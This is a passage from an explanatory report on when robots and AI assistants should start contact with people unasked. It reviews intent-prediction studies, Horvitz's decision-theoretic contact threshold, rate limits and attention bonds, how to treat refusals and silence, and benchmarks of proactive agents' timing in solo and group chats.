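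Predictions are also less accurate the earlier they are made. On HUI360 tracks long enough for the comparison, the LSTM's AUC was 0.97 a third of a second before contact, 0.89 at one second and 0.77 at two. The base rate in the full test was 15.8%. At a normal walking pace, someone one second away is about 1.4 metres from the robot and has nearly finished approaching. One second is enough warning for a robot to stop or turn its screen towards them, but it is little use for deciding whether to cross a hall and speak to someone.

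HUI360 probably makes people look more predictable than they would be around a new robot. The researchers wanted to capture how people act once they are used to the robot, so they discarded some episodes in which people behaved oddly because it was new to them.

### Do the cues work somewhere else?

Yang and colleagues used the same two sets of recordings to find out which cues still work with a different robot in a different place. They trained models on one set and tested them on the other, without using the second set to adjust anything.

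| Average precision | HUI360 to New York (base rate 3.0%) | New York to HUI360 (base rate 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the person's box in the last frame | 0.178 | 0.341 |
| Geometry network | 0.129 | 0.277 |
| Pose network | 0.048 | 0.334 |
| Geometry with pose correction | 0.129 | 0.321 |
| Geometry, pose and head direction | 0.140 | 0.328 |
| Decision trees using all three | 0.154 | 0.525 |

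A model trained on people's posture in New York made useful predictions on HUI360, but one trained on HUI360 did barely better than guessing in New York. Yang and colleagues suggest that HUI360 may have had too few interactions to learn from.

As the first row shows, ranking people in New York by how large they looked beat every trained model. This is partly because the video of someone who touches the robot stops a second before contact, when they are bound to be close and so look large. A designer who wants to claim that a system reads body language should therefore show that it beats a measurement of distance.

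Among the head cues, whether a person faces the camera meant the same thing in both datasets. But the up or down head tilt that went with contact in one dataset went with walking past in the other, perhaps because the cameras were at different heights. So facing the robot is the most promising cue to reuse, though it would miss many autistic people.

The thresholds transferred worst. With thresholds chosen on the original data, the neural networks that used geometry detected at most 4% of the interactions in New York and at most 17% on HUI360. The box-size rule detected 61% in New York, but it also flagged 13% of the people who never touched the robot, or about seven false alarms for each correct detection. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers must reset the threshold at each new site before using such a system.

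A simpler detector relies on whether a person is facing the robot. *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let people use a home robot without first saying its name. The system applies a fixed rule rather than learning about intent from data. It assumes someone wants to interact if they speak while facing the robot, or silently face it for two consecutive periods of two to three seconds each.

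The rule had a precision of 86% and a recall of 95%. Without the silent option, recall fell to 70%. The test involved two participants in one room, and Yun and colleagues don't report the number of trials or the base rate. Nineteen correct detections, one miss and three false alarms would produce the 86% and 95%, so the test may have been very small. The rule makes sense in a home, where few people stare at a familiar appliance for five seconds without a reason, but in a shopping centre it would pick out everyone who had stopped to look.

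### Robots that label their own encounters

Labelling video by hand is slow, and the transfer results suggest that developers may need new labels for every site. *Self-Supervised Prediction of the Intention to Interact with a Service Robot* (Abbate, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that labels its own training data. It tracks everyone who comes near, and labels a person's whole track "interacted" if they use the robot or "did not interact" if they leave without using it. It trains on these labels and repeats the process as more people pass.

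For their main test, Abbate and colleagues put a sensor above an office coffee machine and collected more than 3,400 tracks. The sensor could not detect button presses, so they counted anyone who stayed within a metre of the machine for five seconds as a user. They found this a reliable substitute, though it could presumably mislabel a colleague who stood there chatting.

The models had AUCs of up to 0.94, but distance alone had an AUC of 0.91. Abbate and colleagues therefore compared only people who were about equally far from the machine. In that comparison, models using only distance at a single moment did no better than guessing, while those that also used body direction and movement still beat guessing. Predictions were better for people further away, because those nearby often hung around talking. Performance improved quickly over roughly the first 1,500 tracks and slowly after that.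 Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues list the number of interactions in this dataset as unknown, so there is no base rate to compare the scores with.

Abbate and colleagues also tried the method on robots. A model trained on one person's visits to a chocolate-serving robot scored an AUC of 0.99 with a different robot and 12 other people, on average more than three seconds before contact. But the base rate was 50%, and the researchers had told participants either to walk up and touch the robot or to pretend they had no time for it. People pretending to be busy probably make it obvious.

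A robot can learn who will interact through self-labelling, but it learns nothing about the other two targets this way. A visitor who was too shy to come over gets the same label as one who had no interest. Once the robot starts making offers, its labels also depend on whom it approached, which is a problem for training.

### Chocolates in two crowded places

Yang and colleagues review earlier work, including a deployment that used this kind of predictor. In *A Service Robot in the Wild*, Arreghini, Abbate and colleagues (2024) placed a small robot with a box of chocolates on a table at a university campus in Lugano, first by the canteen entrance and then in a corridor between classrooms. Signs invited people to help themselves.

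The robot switched between three behaviours every five minutes. In the passive one, it held out the open box and did not move. In the distance-based one, it turned and offered the box to anyone within 1.5 metres. In the intention-based one, it did this for anyone its model rated more than 85% likely to interact. The researchers tracked 1,777 people in just over five hours.

| | Passive | Distance | Predicted intention |
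|---|---|---|---|
| People tracked | 351 | 695 | 777 |
| Offers per 100 people | None | 26.5 | 32.7 |
| Offers that succeeded | None | 35.9% | 44.9% |
| Unsuccessful offers per 100 people | None | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| People who reached for a chocolate | 15.4% | 19.3% | 18.4% |

Arreghini and colleagues conclude that offers based on predicted intention were better targeted because people accepted a larger share of them, though the difference is only borderline by a standard statistical test. Prediction did not improve results across all passers-by. The intention-based robot made more offers, so it made about as many unsuccessful ones per passer-by as the distance-based robot, and slightly fewer people reached for a chocolate.

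An unsuccessful offer of chocolate is a very mild intrusion, and some of the people who ignored it may have enjoyed it. The researchers did not ask them, because they thought a survey would be impractical with so many people and had noticed that people kept away from the robot when researchers stood near it.

### Why people come to a robot

Even a perfect prediction of who will interact doesn't show what they want. For *What Drives You to Interact?* (2025), Koike, Okafuji and colleagues put a 27-centimetre talking robot beside the map in an Osaka shopping mall for two days. It greeted people it detected and gave directions. The researchers studied video of 232 groups that stopped to look at the robot and sorted them by apparent motive, though some groups had more than one.

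- Function (28.4%): they wanted directions.
- Experiment (29.3%): they wanted to find out what the robot could do. Many asked the way to a shop and then walked off in the opposite direction.
- Curiosity (36.6%): they were interested in the robot itself. They told it that it was cute or asked its name, but 51 of these 85 groups never spoke to it.
- Education (12.1%): an adult, usually a parent, wanted a child to meet the robot.

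A predictor that learned from these encounters would treat a lost shopper and someone testing the robot the same way, since both walked up and asked for directions. Families would be even harder to classify, because some children hid behind the adult or refused to go near the robot while someone else in the group wanted the encounter.

People looking for directions often came from the map, and noticed the robot only because it spoke. This is some of the best evidence that a robot can help by speaking first, at least where many people need what it offers. Koike and colleagues suggest using location as a clue to motive, and it may well be a better one than posture. But they judged motives from video without interviewing anyone, and they left out everyone who heard the greeting and kept walking.

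### Who would welcome an approach?

A robot has to approach some people who don't want to interact in order to learn who does. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a hidden operator drove a robotic trash barrel around a university café at lunchtime for five days, deliberately approaching people whether or not they looked available. The robot sometimes came from behind or interrupted conversations. Of the 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing rubbish away and 64 with no sign of interest.

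Two experts then watched the video in two-second clips and marked each one "approach", "leave" or "keep probing". They agreed closely on when there was enough evidence to decide, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the labels record the judgments of experienced robot operators, who could agree with each other and still misread what the diners felt.

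Bu and colleagues used these observations to design a two-stage system. A simple detector waits until someone's gaze shifts or the robot comes within 1.2 metres of them. It then triggers a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the person wants service. The model analyses the clip five times, and if its answers conflict too much, the robot keeps probing. In this café, probing meant driving towards people, so the robot would bother them for longer when the model's answers conflicted. Further probing would be sensible if it meant waiting at a distance.

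Small vision-language models can be very poor at such judgements. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues, 2026) tested them on single frames of people around an information robot. The models had to pick which of four options described what one person was doing, such as waiting for a turn or approaching to talk. Guessing would score 25%. One model scored 34%, and 37% after the researchers added a component that let it re-examine the image in light of the question. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, and a single frame doesn't show whether someone is slowing down or walking away.

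### What watching costs the people who walk past

A system that predicts who will interact has to watch everyone, because nobody can be ruled out in advance. HUI360 has more than ten tracks of people who never touched the robot for each track of someone who did, and the ratio in the New York recordings is 65 to 1, so most of the people observed got nothing in return.

Researchers usually tell the public about recording with a notice. In the café, flyers at the entrances announced the recording, and the study treated walking in as consent. This is weak evidence of consent under Simmons's conditions for inferring it from conduct. People who missed the flyer didn't know there was anything to object to, and those who read it could avoid the camera only by having lunch elsewhere. In the Osaka mall, the notice stood next to the robot, so people were probably on camera before they could read it.

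Withdrawing afterwards can also require giving up some privacy. The HUI360 team emailed the building's employees, put up posters and promised to delete the data of anyone who asked. They found those people in the recordings with facial recognition and then checked the matches by hand, so anyone who objected to being on video had to let the researchers identify their face.

Designers can reduce these drawbacks by recording less. Abbate and colleagues stored only the positions of people's joints, and Arreghini and colleagues stored body positions and the robot's predictions, but no images. Facial data may not always be worth collecting. On HUI360, adding 242 facial points to the LSTM lowered its AUC from 0.91 to 0.88, at a base rate of 15.8%. But in the transfer from New York to HUI360, adding head direction raised the decision trees' average precision from 0.43 to 0.53, at a base rate of 16.7%.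 A robot could get some of that benefit by calculating head direction immediately and then deleting the image.

Self-labelling makes it harder to delete data about people who ignored the robot, because training requires examples of them as well as of people who used it. Abbate and colleagues kept every track so that they could retrain the model from scratch. In a place like the New York squares, nearly all of the stored data would come from people who had shown no interest in the robot.

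## How sure must an agent be before it makes contact?

How sure an agent must be depends on how much good a welcome contact would do and how much harm an unwanted one would do. If an unwanted contact does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the agent should make contact only if it is more than 75% sure the contact would be welcome.

This reasoning comes from decision theory. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that offered to open the calendar when its user read an email about a meeting. LookOut used the email's text to estimate how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

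### The contact threshold

There are four possible outcomes, because the person may or may not welcome contact, and in each case the agent may make contact or stay silent. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities, and picks the action with the higher total. For contact, the calculation needs only three quantities:

- p is the probability that the person would welcome contact.
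- B is the benefit of contacting someone who welcomes it, compared with staying silent.
- C is the cost of contacting someone who doesn't, compared with staying silent.

Silence then counts as zero, and contact has this expected value:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Contact beats silence when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.8, the expected value of contact is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At p = 0.7, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the agent should stay silent. B already includes the harm of a missed contact, so a designer who adds a separate penalty for silence counts that harm twice.

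Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that inaction does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. For the traveller with the cancelled flight, B might be 12 if the last seat on the next flight could be taken overnight. With C still at 3, the phone should make a noise if there is more than a 20% chance that its owner would want it to. If the airline has already rebooked the traveller, B might be only 0.5, which raises the threshold to 86%.

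The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and many systems estimate it badly. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but multiplies B by the probability that the person needs help, so the threshold rises when help is probably unnecessary. On 233 recorded episodes of people coding, writing and going about daily life, 23% of its model's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier model. Three language models, not the people in the recordings, judged which offers were wanted. With B = 1 and C = 3, the average gain is still only 0.08 per offer when 23% are unwanted.

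Fu and colleagues also tested thresholds with poorly calibrated estimates of need. A fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 of 81%, while one calculated from costs alone had an F1 of 47%. F1 ignores those costs, so the test is slightly unfair to the cost-based threshold. But that threshold also missed more people who wanted help, and a larger share of its offers were unwanted (40% against 28%). A designer with unreliable probabilities may therefore do better with a simple fixed threshold than with one calculated from costs.

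### Asking first

Horvitz's third option is to ask. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted service, but it slightly delays a wanted one. The agent can also give a quiet cue that people can easily ignore, like the availability display that Kato and colleagues gave their mall robot. The invented values below show how the options compare.

| Option | Value if welcome | Value if unwelcome | Best when the chance of a welcome is |
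|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | Below 4% |
| Give a quiet cue | 0.5 | −0.02 | 4% to 31% |
| Ask first | 0.9 | −0.2 | 31% to 97% |
| Make full contact | 1 | −3 | Above 97% |

When the chance of a welcome is 50%, the question is worth 0.35 and the cue 0.24, while full contact would lose 1. The lighter options also raise the probability of a welcome needed to justify full contact from 75% to 97%, because an agent that can easily check has less reason to guess.

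The cue is worth only 0.5 to someone who would welcome contact, because many people will miss it. When a website asks to send notifications, for example, Google's Chrome browser normally interrupts with a prompt, but if the user is very unlikely to agree, it shows a small label in the address bar instead. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Interrupt Me*, surveyed about 13,100 people while the label was on their screen, and 51% had not noticed it. In an earlier experiment with 40 million users, quiet prompts reduced unnecessary denials and dismissals by up to 30%, while the share of requests that people granted fell by no more than about 5%. A cue that half of people miss can therefore work well when few of them want what it offers.

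A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have agents ask only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. If the benefit of welcome contact is B = 1 and the harm of unwelcome contact is C = 3, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.75 to an agent that is 75% sure contact is welcome, but only 0.15 to one that is 95% sure and 0.05 to one that is 5% sure. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

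A version of this method did worse in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), where it did not reduce the burden of questions in customer-service tasks with simulated users. Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the paper's measure of that burden by only 16%, whereas a hard limit of one to three questions reduced it by 36% to 73%. With these limits, the models kept most of their task scores but lost between a fifth and a half of what asking questions had added to them. An agent that is allowed to ask questions therefore probably needs a limit on how often it asks.

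Asking first fails when the question is as intrusive as the contact itself. It can be the best option only if its ratio of cost to benefit is lower than C/B. In the table's example, a question that cost an unwilling person 2.7 or more would never be worth asking. An agent can ask "May I email you?" only by email or by something more intrusive, and a midnight phone call asking permission to wake someone wakes them anyway. In these cases, the agent should wait, find a less intrusive cue, or, if it is sure enough, make contact without asking. If it does write to a stranger, one short message that explains everything is better than a request for permission to send that message.

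The answer may also be unreliable. Sommers and Bohns asked students to hand over their phones, and nearly all did, though many felt little freedom to refuse. An agent therefore can't be certain that a person who says "yes" on the spot is willing.

### When many senders write to one person

Suppose the retired engineer is 80% likely to welcome a question about the bridge. With B = 1 and C = 3, the sender expects a gain of 0.2 and writes. But the engineer has already had a dozen messages that week, and another unwanted one would now do three times the harm (C = 9). This raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 and turns the expected gain of 0.2 into an expected loss of 1. None of the senders can see the others' messages.

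*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) compares unsolicited messages to pollution, because senders use up recipients' attention without compensating them. Even a sender who knew about the other messages might write too readily, since each message makes the next one more of a burden. Errors make the problem worse. If 50 agents separately consider writing to the engineer, the ones that write will tend to be those that overestimated how welcome they were. A company that runs agents for many users could at least check how many of its agents have already written to the same address.

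One remedy is a rate limit, set by a company that carries messages for many senders. Google, which delivers website notifications to Chrome users, limits disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute and tightens the limit for repeat offenders (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026, *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*). But 1,000 a minute is still 1.44 million a day, and no limit on individual senders will stop a hundred of them from writing to the same person once each. A limit on how many messages each person receives would prevent that, but early senders could use it up before an urgent message arrived.

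People can also join a shared do-not-contact list. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had about 258.5 million phone numbers on its Do Not Call Registry in September 2025. Complaints about unwanted calls rose that year but were still about 48% lower than in 2021, though the registry may not be the reason. In 2004, the FTC advised Congress against a similar list for email. It warned that spammers would use the list as a directory of working addresses, and that nobody could enforce it without a reliable way to verify who had sent a message. A list can also block contact that a person would welcome. An engineer who joined one to avoid sales pitches might never hear from the person researching the bridge.

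Loder and colleagues propose that a stranger who wants to write should first put down an "attention bond", a sum that the recipient chooses and can keep if the message was a waste of time. Under the threshold rule, a sender who gains 1 from a welcome message and loses a bond of 9 on an unwelcome one should write only if the message is more than 90% likely to be welcome. Recipients know how full their inboxes are, so they can raise the bond from 3 to 9 after a busy week. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which charging for email made senders more selective, which is some evidence that prices work.

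The main objection is that a bond also tests how much money the sender can afford to lose. *Attention Bonds*, a 2008 post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, points out that two dollars is a large part of a week's disposable income for someone writing from a cybercafe in Ghana. A well-funded sales agent would hardly notice that amount. The post also predicts that fraudsters would trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds.

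### Can a large benefit replace permission?

The threshold rule can justify contacting someone who will probably resent it. If C = 3 and B = 97, the threshold is 3%, so the agent should contact someone who is 95% likely to resent the contact and 5% likely to welcome it. People who think about contact in terms of rights object that no benefit can replace permission. They can add that a single value of C ignores big differences between people, since a message that mildly annoys most recipients may frighten someone who has had a stalker.

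*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on assistants that act unasked, builds a version of this objection into its model. The agent keeps a record of the permissions people have actually given and rules out any action the record doesn't cover before it compares benefits and drawbacks. It can't add a permission to the record by guessing that someone would be willing, although it may still be able to ask for one.

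If applied strictly to strangers, this threshold would forbid almost every first approach, including asking for directions to a church. The doorstep custom in *Jardines* suggests a better arrangement, in which people may approach briefly but the recipient can withdraw that permission. An agent should first check whether a refusal, a law or a well-known custom rules out contact, and apply the threshold only if none of them does.

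The rights view also has to settle whose benefit B measures. If B counts the user's benefit, an agent could justify bothering the engineer by how badly the user wants the story. If B counts only the recipient's, nobody could ask for directions, because Lea gained little or nothing from helping Blanche. A reasonable compromise is to count the user's benefit only for small requests that people customarily make to strangers, and never to let it outweigh a refusal.

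Others worry that agents will be too quiet. Someone struggling with a benefits form, for example, may be too embarrassed to ask for help. Tang and colleagues explain why a system's records miss such people. The system can record when someone rejects a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it can't tell whether the person needed help. If developers reward it for accepted offers, it will learn to favour moments when people easily say yes.

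This welfare objection mostly concerns the value of B, which designers will set too low if they rely on complaints and acceptances. It is a good reason to speak up when need is likely and serious, especially as people may miss a quiet cue, but a much weaker reason to override a refusal. Embarrassment leads some people to turn down help they need, but giving them an easy way to change their minds later respects their decision better than making a second offer.

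### Emergencies, children and people in care

If a pedestrian is about to step in front of a tram, B is so large that an agent should shout a warning even on very weak evidence. The rights view can accept this too, since there is no time to ask and almost anyone would agree to a warning. Tang and colleagues' account of proactive decisions excludes cases where a protocol requires the agent to raise the alarm, because the agent cannot then choose to stay silent.

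But any sender can claim that its message is urgent. An emergency exception should therefore depend on something others can check, such as a smoke alarm or a detected fall, and should cover only the warning and the help that follows. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one. If an agent warns people about dangers that are each 1% likely, about 99 out of 100 warnings will be false.

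Children can show that they want attention, but they can't always consent to what comes with it. A child who waves at a robot may want to play, but that doesn't give the robot permission to record the child or advertise to them. A parent can give that permission on a young child's behalf. The child's reluctance should still count, so a robot should back off from a child who hides behind an adult, even if the adult is encouraging them. If a child is crying alone in a shopping centre, the robot can alert staff without questioning the child.

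An agent that cares for someone can fail in its duty by staying silent. A medication assistant that detects a missed dose should mention it, because reminding the patient is its job. The patient, or whoever arranges their care if the patient can't decide, should settle in advance when the assistant may repeat a reminder or call a relative. Its duty to give reminders doesn't give it permission to chat. A patient who can't leave the room can't walk away from a robot, so the robot should respond to even slight signs of refusal.

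### After a refusal, a silence or an unclear answer

A refusal should end the attempt. LookOut's users could say "no", "not now" or "go away", or close the message, and its animated helper would nod and disappear. The nod showed them that the program had registered the refusal, whereas diners could not always tell whether the robotic trash barrel had registered theirs.

An agent should record a refusal as a withdrawal of permission. If it only lowered its estimate of p, a large enough B could still justify another message despite the refusal. The refusal should cover what the person turned down and anything similar, so declining a voucher rules out other vouchers but not a fire warning. "Not now" may leave room for one later attempt, but "no" does not. A company's agents should also share refusals so that the person doesn't have to refuse each agent separately.

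Silence is harder to interpret. Chrome users ignored 99% of the quiet prompts, yet 25% of the people Harbach and colleagues surveyed said they were very or extremely likely to allow the website's request. That figure may be too high, because only about 1% of those invited took the survey and people don't always do what they say they will. But half of the respondents had not noticed the prompt, and only 40% could pick out a useful way to allow the request. Many of those who ignored the prompt had therefore not decided whether to allow the request.

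Even weak evidence, such as silence, can be reason enough not to send a second message. Suppose, as before, that the engineer was 80% likely to welcome the email. Suppose also that 60% of people who welcome such emails never reply, compared with 95% of those who don't welcome them. If the engineer doesn't reply, the chance that they welcomed the email falls from 80% to 72%, which is below the 75% threshold. A reminder would also bother an unwilling recipient more than the first email did, which raises the threshold further.

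Repeated silence is stronger evidence. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with less than 1% of notifications. Chrome now withdraws permission from sites that send many notifications to people who hardly ever respond, even if those people once agreed to receive them. It tells users when it does this and lets them restore the permission. In tests, total clicks on notifications barely fell, which suggests people had wanted few of the ones they lost.

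An unclear answer, such as "maybe later" or "that's interesting", often comes from someone who finds it awkward to say no. Horvitz recommends that a system do less when it is unsure. When LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing a day. An agent that gets an unclear answer can similarly say how to reach it, in case the person does want to talk, and then stop. If the person still seems to be listening, the agent might first ask one short question, but it should treat a second unclear answer as a no.

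## When should an assistant contact its own user unasked?

An assistant has good grounds to contact its user unasked when it has news about a task the user gave it and the news can't wait until the user next opens the app. Installing the assistant isn't sufficient grounds, because it shows only that someone wants help when they ask for it. Many people who install one would be annoyed if it started asking them questions unprompted.

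An assistant's permission to contact its user unasked usually comes from the task the user gave it. Simmons noted that some acts are pointless unless the person doing them is prepared to agree to what follows. Asking an assistant to watch a flight is one of them, because watching is useless if the assistant can't report a cancellation. The request therefore permits messages about a cancellation and probably a gate change, but not hotel offers at the destination.

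Assistants that decide when to contact a user also need permission to watch that user. To detect that someone is stuck, a program has to follow what they are doing, sometimes by capturing the screen every second. A user could welcome the help but object to being watched, so a designer should ask about the help and the watching separately.

### Good and bad moments to interrupt

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded four university administrators in their offices for 602 hours. About twice an hour, a computer prompted them to rate how interruptible they were. Of the 672 prompts they were present for, 215 (32%) count as "highly non-interruptible", including 54 that they heard but did not answer within 30 seconds. The recordings showed that they were nearly always on the phone or with a visitor when they did not answer, so the researchers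 could interpret this silence much more safely than an assistant can interpret an unanswered message.

Forty other people then watched clips from the offices and estimated how interruptible the administrators were. They distinguished the worst moments from the rest with 76.9% accuracy. A statistical model based on simple sensor readings was 82.4% accurate. Both are modest improvements on 68%, the accuracy of always guessing that the moment was not one of the worst. The researchers simulated the sensors by coding the recordings by hand, and real sensors could make more mistakes.

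Being interruptible is different from welcoming a particular message. Someone waiting for a kettle to boil may be highly interruptible and still not want to hear from a shopping assistant. An assistant also cannot assume that an ignored notification is harmless. Fogarty and colleagues cite experiments by Czerwinski and others in which instant-message notifications disrupted people's work even when ignored.

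The timing of an interruption also affects people's emotional state and how favourably they judge the interrupter. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found this in *If Not Now, When?* by dividing tasks into steps, predicting how mentally demanding each moment would be, and interrupting people at different points. According to Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, waiting for a better moment in a task reduces the usual harm to speed, accuracy and mood. An assistant should therefore hold non-urgent news until the user reaches a natural break.

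In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while electrodes measured the skin conductance of their fingers and software tracked their mouse movements. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, the program offered an explanation written by a language model. After each question, it adjusted its threshold for offering help based on how the person had done and how they had responded to any offer. For comparison, each person also used a version that adjusted the threshold at random and one that adjusted it in the wrong direction.

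| Average result | Correct adjustment | Random adjustment | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Need for help judged correctly | 61% | 48% | 43% |

This is good evidence that people welcome some help they did not ask for. Such help also addresses a problem, since earlier surveys cited in the paper found that often fewer than 10% of respondents open optional explanations. But these volunteers had agreed in advance to the electrodes and the offers. The two comparison versions were also deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show that sensing works better than a fixed rule or a prominent help button.

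### Predicting a request before it comes

Most assistants will have to rely on what happens on the screen. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. They took a screenshot every second and divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved a language model. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell from the previous five minutes that the user is about to turn to an AI for help.

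Models given only instructions did poorly. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the moments when users turned to an AI but, judging from its scores, it also flagged about 86% of the other moments. Both models are weaker than the best ones available by late 2026.

DeepSeek-V3.2's precision was 60.8%, so about four in ten of its offers would have come at the wrong time. The user turned to an AI at about half of the moments in the test. If that share were only a quarter, precision would fall to about 34%. The model might do somewhat better than that in practice, because the researchers chose the test's other moments to be misleadingly similar to those when the user turned to an AI.

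Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 examples of real behaviour, but only to 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic examples. One likely reason is that people make several requests to AI close together and then leave a long gap, whereas a language model that simulated users spread its requests far more evenly. An assistant trained on simulated users could therefore keep making offers during the long gaps.

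The larger problem is that the benchmark counts an offer as correct if the user was about to open a chatbot. That user wanted help but was going to ask for it anyway, so an offer a few seconds earlier gains them little and may interrupt them while they work out what to ask. The benchmark also counts a user who needed help but never thought of asking an AI as someone who should be left alone. Robots that label their own encounters have the same weakness.

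### Can a small gate decide?

Before an assistant works out what to say, a gate decides whether it should speak at all. Using a large language model as the gate takes a lot of computation, because the model must reread the user's recent activity at every check, even when the assistant stays silent. One desktop demonstration checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a much smaller gate. It links each thing a user does to the files, applications and web pages involved. If someone edits a script, searches for an error message and edits the script again, the gate can connect the two edits without having to infer from a written description that they involve the same file. It then scores whether to offer help and ranks the items the help should concern. A language model writes the suggestion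 only if the score reaches 0.5.

The gate has 1.16 million trainable parameters, plus a fixed text encoder of 109 million. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Its AUC for identifying events that called for help was 0.738, compared with 0.668 for the best language model used as a gate. Those language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that the small gate is better at this than the strongest models.

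Adding the gate and its list of items raised the F1 of all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points. Better timing probably accounted for less than half of that improvement, and identifying the right file to talk about mattered more. When Liu and colleagues kept the list but had the models make a suggestion at every event, average F1 fell by 3.2 points. It fell by 8.6 points when they kept the timing but replaced the list with unrelated items.

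The gate was also worse at recognising when to stay silent. In about 14% of the test events, every possible suggestion was annotated as rejected, and the gate's AUC for separating these events from the rest was only 0.639. Even with the gate, 43% of the suggestions from one model, Qwen3-8B, were wrong, down from 85% without it. The suggestions were judged by a trained model, not by the people whose activity was used in the test.

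Even so, a separate gate has two advantages for consent. It can run on the user's computer, so the continuous record of their activity can stay there, although the language model still receives the recent history whenever the gate opens. A designer can also place fixed rules in front of the gate, such as "never during a video call", which a high score cannot override. The scores should not go straight into the cost-benefit threshold for contact, though, because in a calibration test they differed from the observed rates by about 33 percentage points on average.

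### When several people share a chat

In a group chat, an assistant that speaks interrupts everyone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked people in group chats when they would have wanted a message. Their benchmark, PITCH, is based on 35 typed conversations among 89 people, mostly from universities, who discussed research or planned trips and events in groups of two to four. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as one giving a bus fare. Members of the group then marked the best place for each message and the range of places they would have accepted, or said that it should not appear.

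All participants in a group chose the same ideal place for only 30% of the messages, though for 77% at least one place was acceptable to everyone. Participants kept their original ideal place 85% of the time after seeing each other's choices and reconsidering, so the disagreements were not just careless answers. Some messages had more than one good place. For example, one group disagreed over whether a snack suggestion belonged where food first came up or where the subject returned much later.

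Only 4% of the 1,091 judgements were that a message should never appear. But participants had written the messages to be useful, and more than a third of the judgements came from the person who wrote the message, so the low figure doesn't mean that groups welcome nearly everything an AI might add.

The researchers then gave 15 models the same messages and had them choose when to send each one as the conversation unfolded. They also recruited outsiders to do the same task.

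| Who chose the place | Matched someone's ideal place | Acceptable to someone | Acceptable to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, live but five messages behind | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Models, after reading the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the messages for which a place acceptable to everyone existed.

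Models deciding live when to send a message usually erred by sending it too early. They sent 46.4% of messages before anyone would have accepted them, and only 1.0% after everyone's acceptable range had ended. Outsiders were early 39.7% of the time, so part of the difficulty is that nobody knows where a conversation will go next. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose a point that someone considered ideal 32.8% of the time, well above the outsiders' average.

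The models' written reasoning suggests why they were so often early. In 92.8% of cases, they justified sending a message only by its relevance to what someone had just said. They considered waiting in 0.14% of cases. A designer could therefore have the gate check whether a later moment would be better, as well as whether the message is relevant. The original question was whether to send the message now, and that wording may also have encouraged the models to send it early.

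If people in a group disagree, the assistant can put the information where anyone can open it, without notifying everyone. Wang and colleagues also suggest letting an assistant wait briefly, then insert its message at the earlier point where it belonged. That works in a threaded text chat but wouldn't in a spoken meeting.

Much other research doesn't consult the people in the conversation. In Yang, Xu and colleagues' *ProACT* (2026), an assistant speaks only when it detects a problem, such as a forgotten budget or an argument going in circles. Language models labelled most of the 3,244 test examples, human reviewers looked at 694 difficult ones, and a language model also scored the assistant's behaviour. The rule is sensible, but the scores mainly show that one model rated another's timing well. The team might prefer to keep arguing a little longer and settle the matter themselves.

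### Spending a limited number of questions

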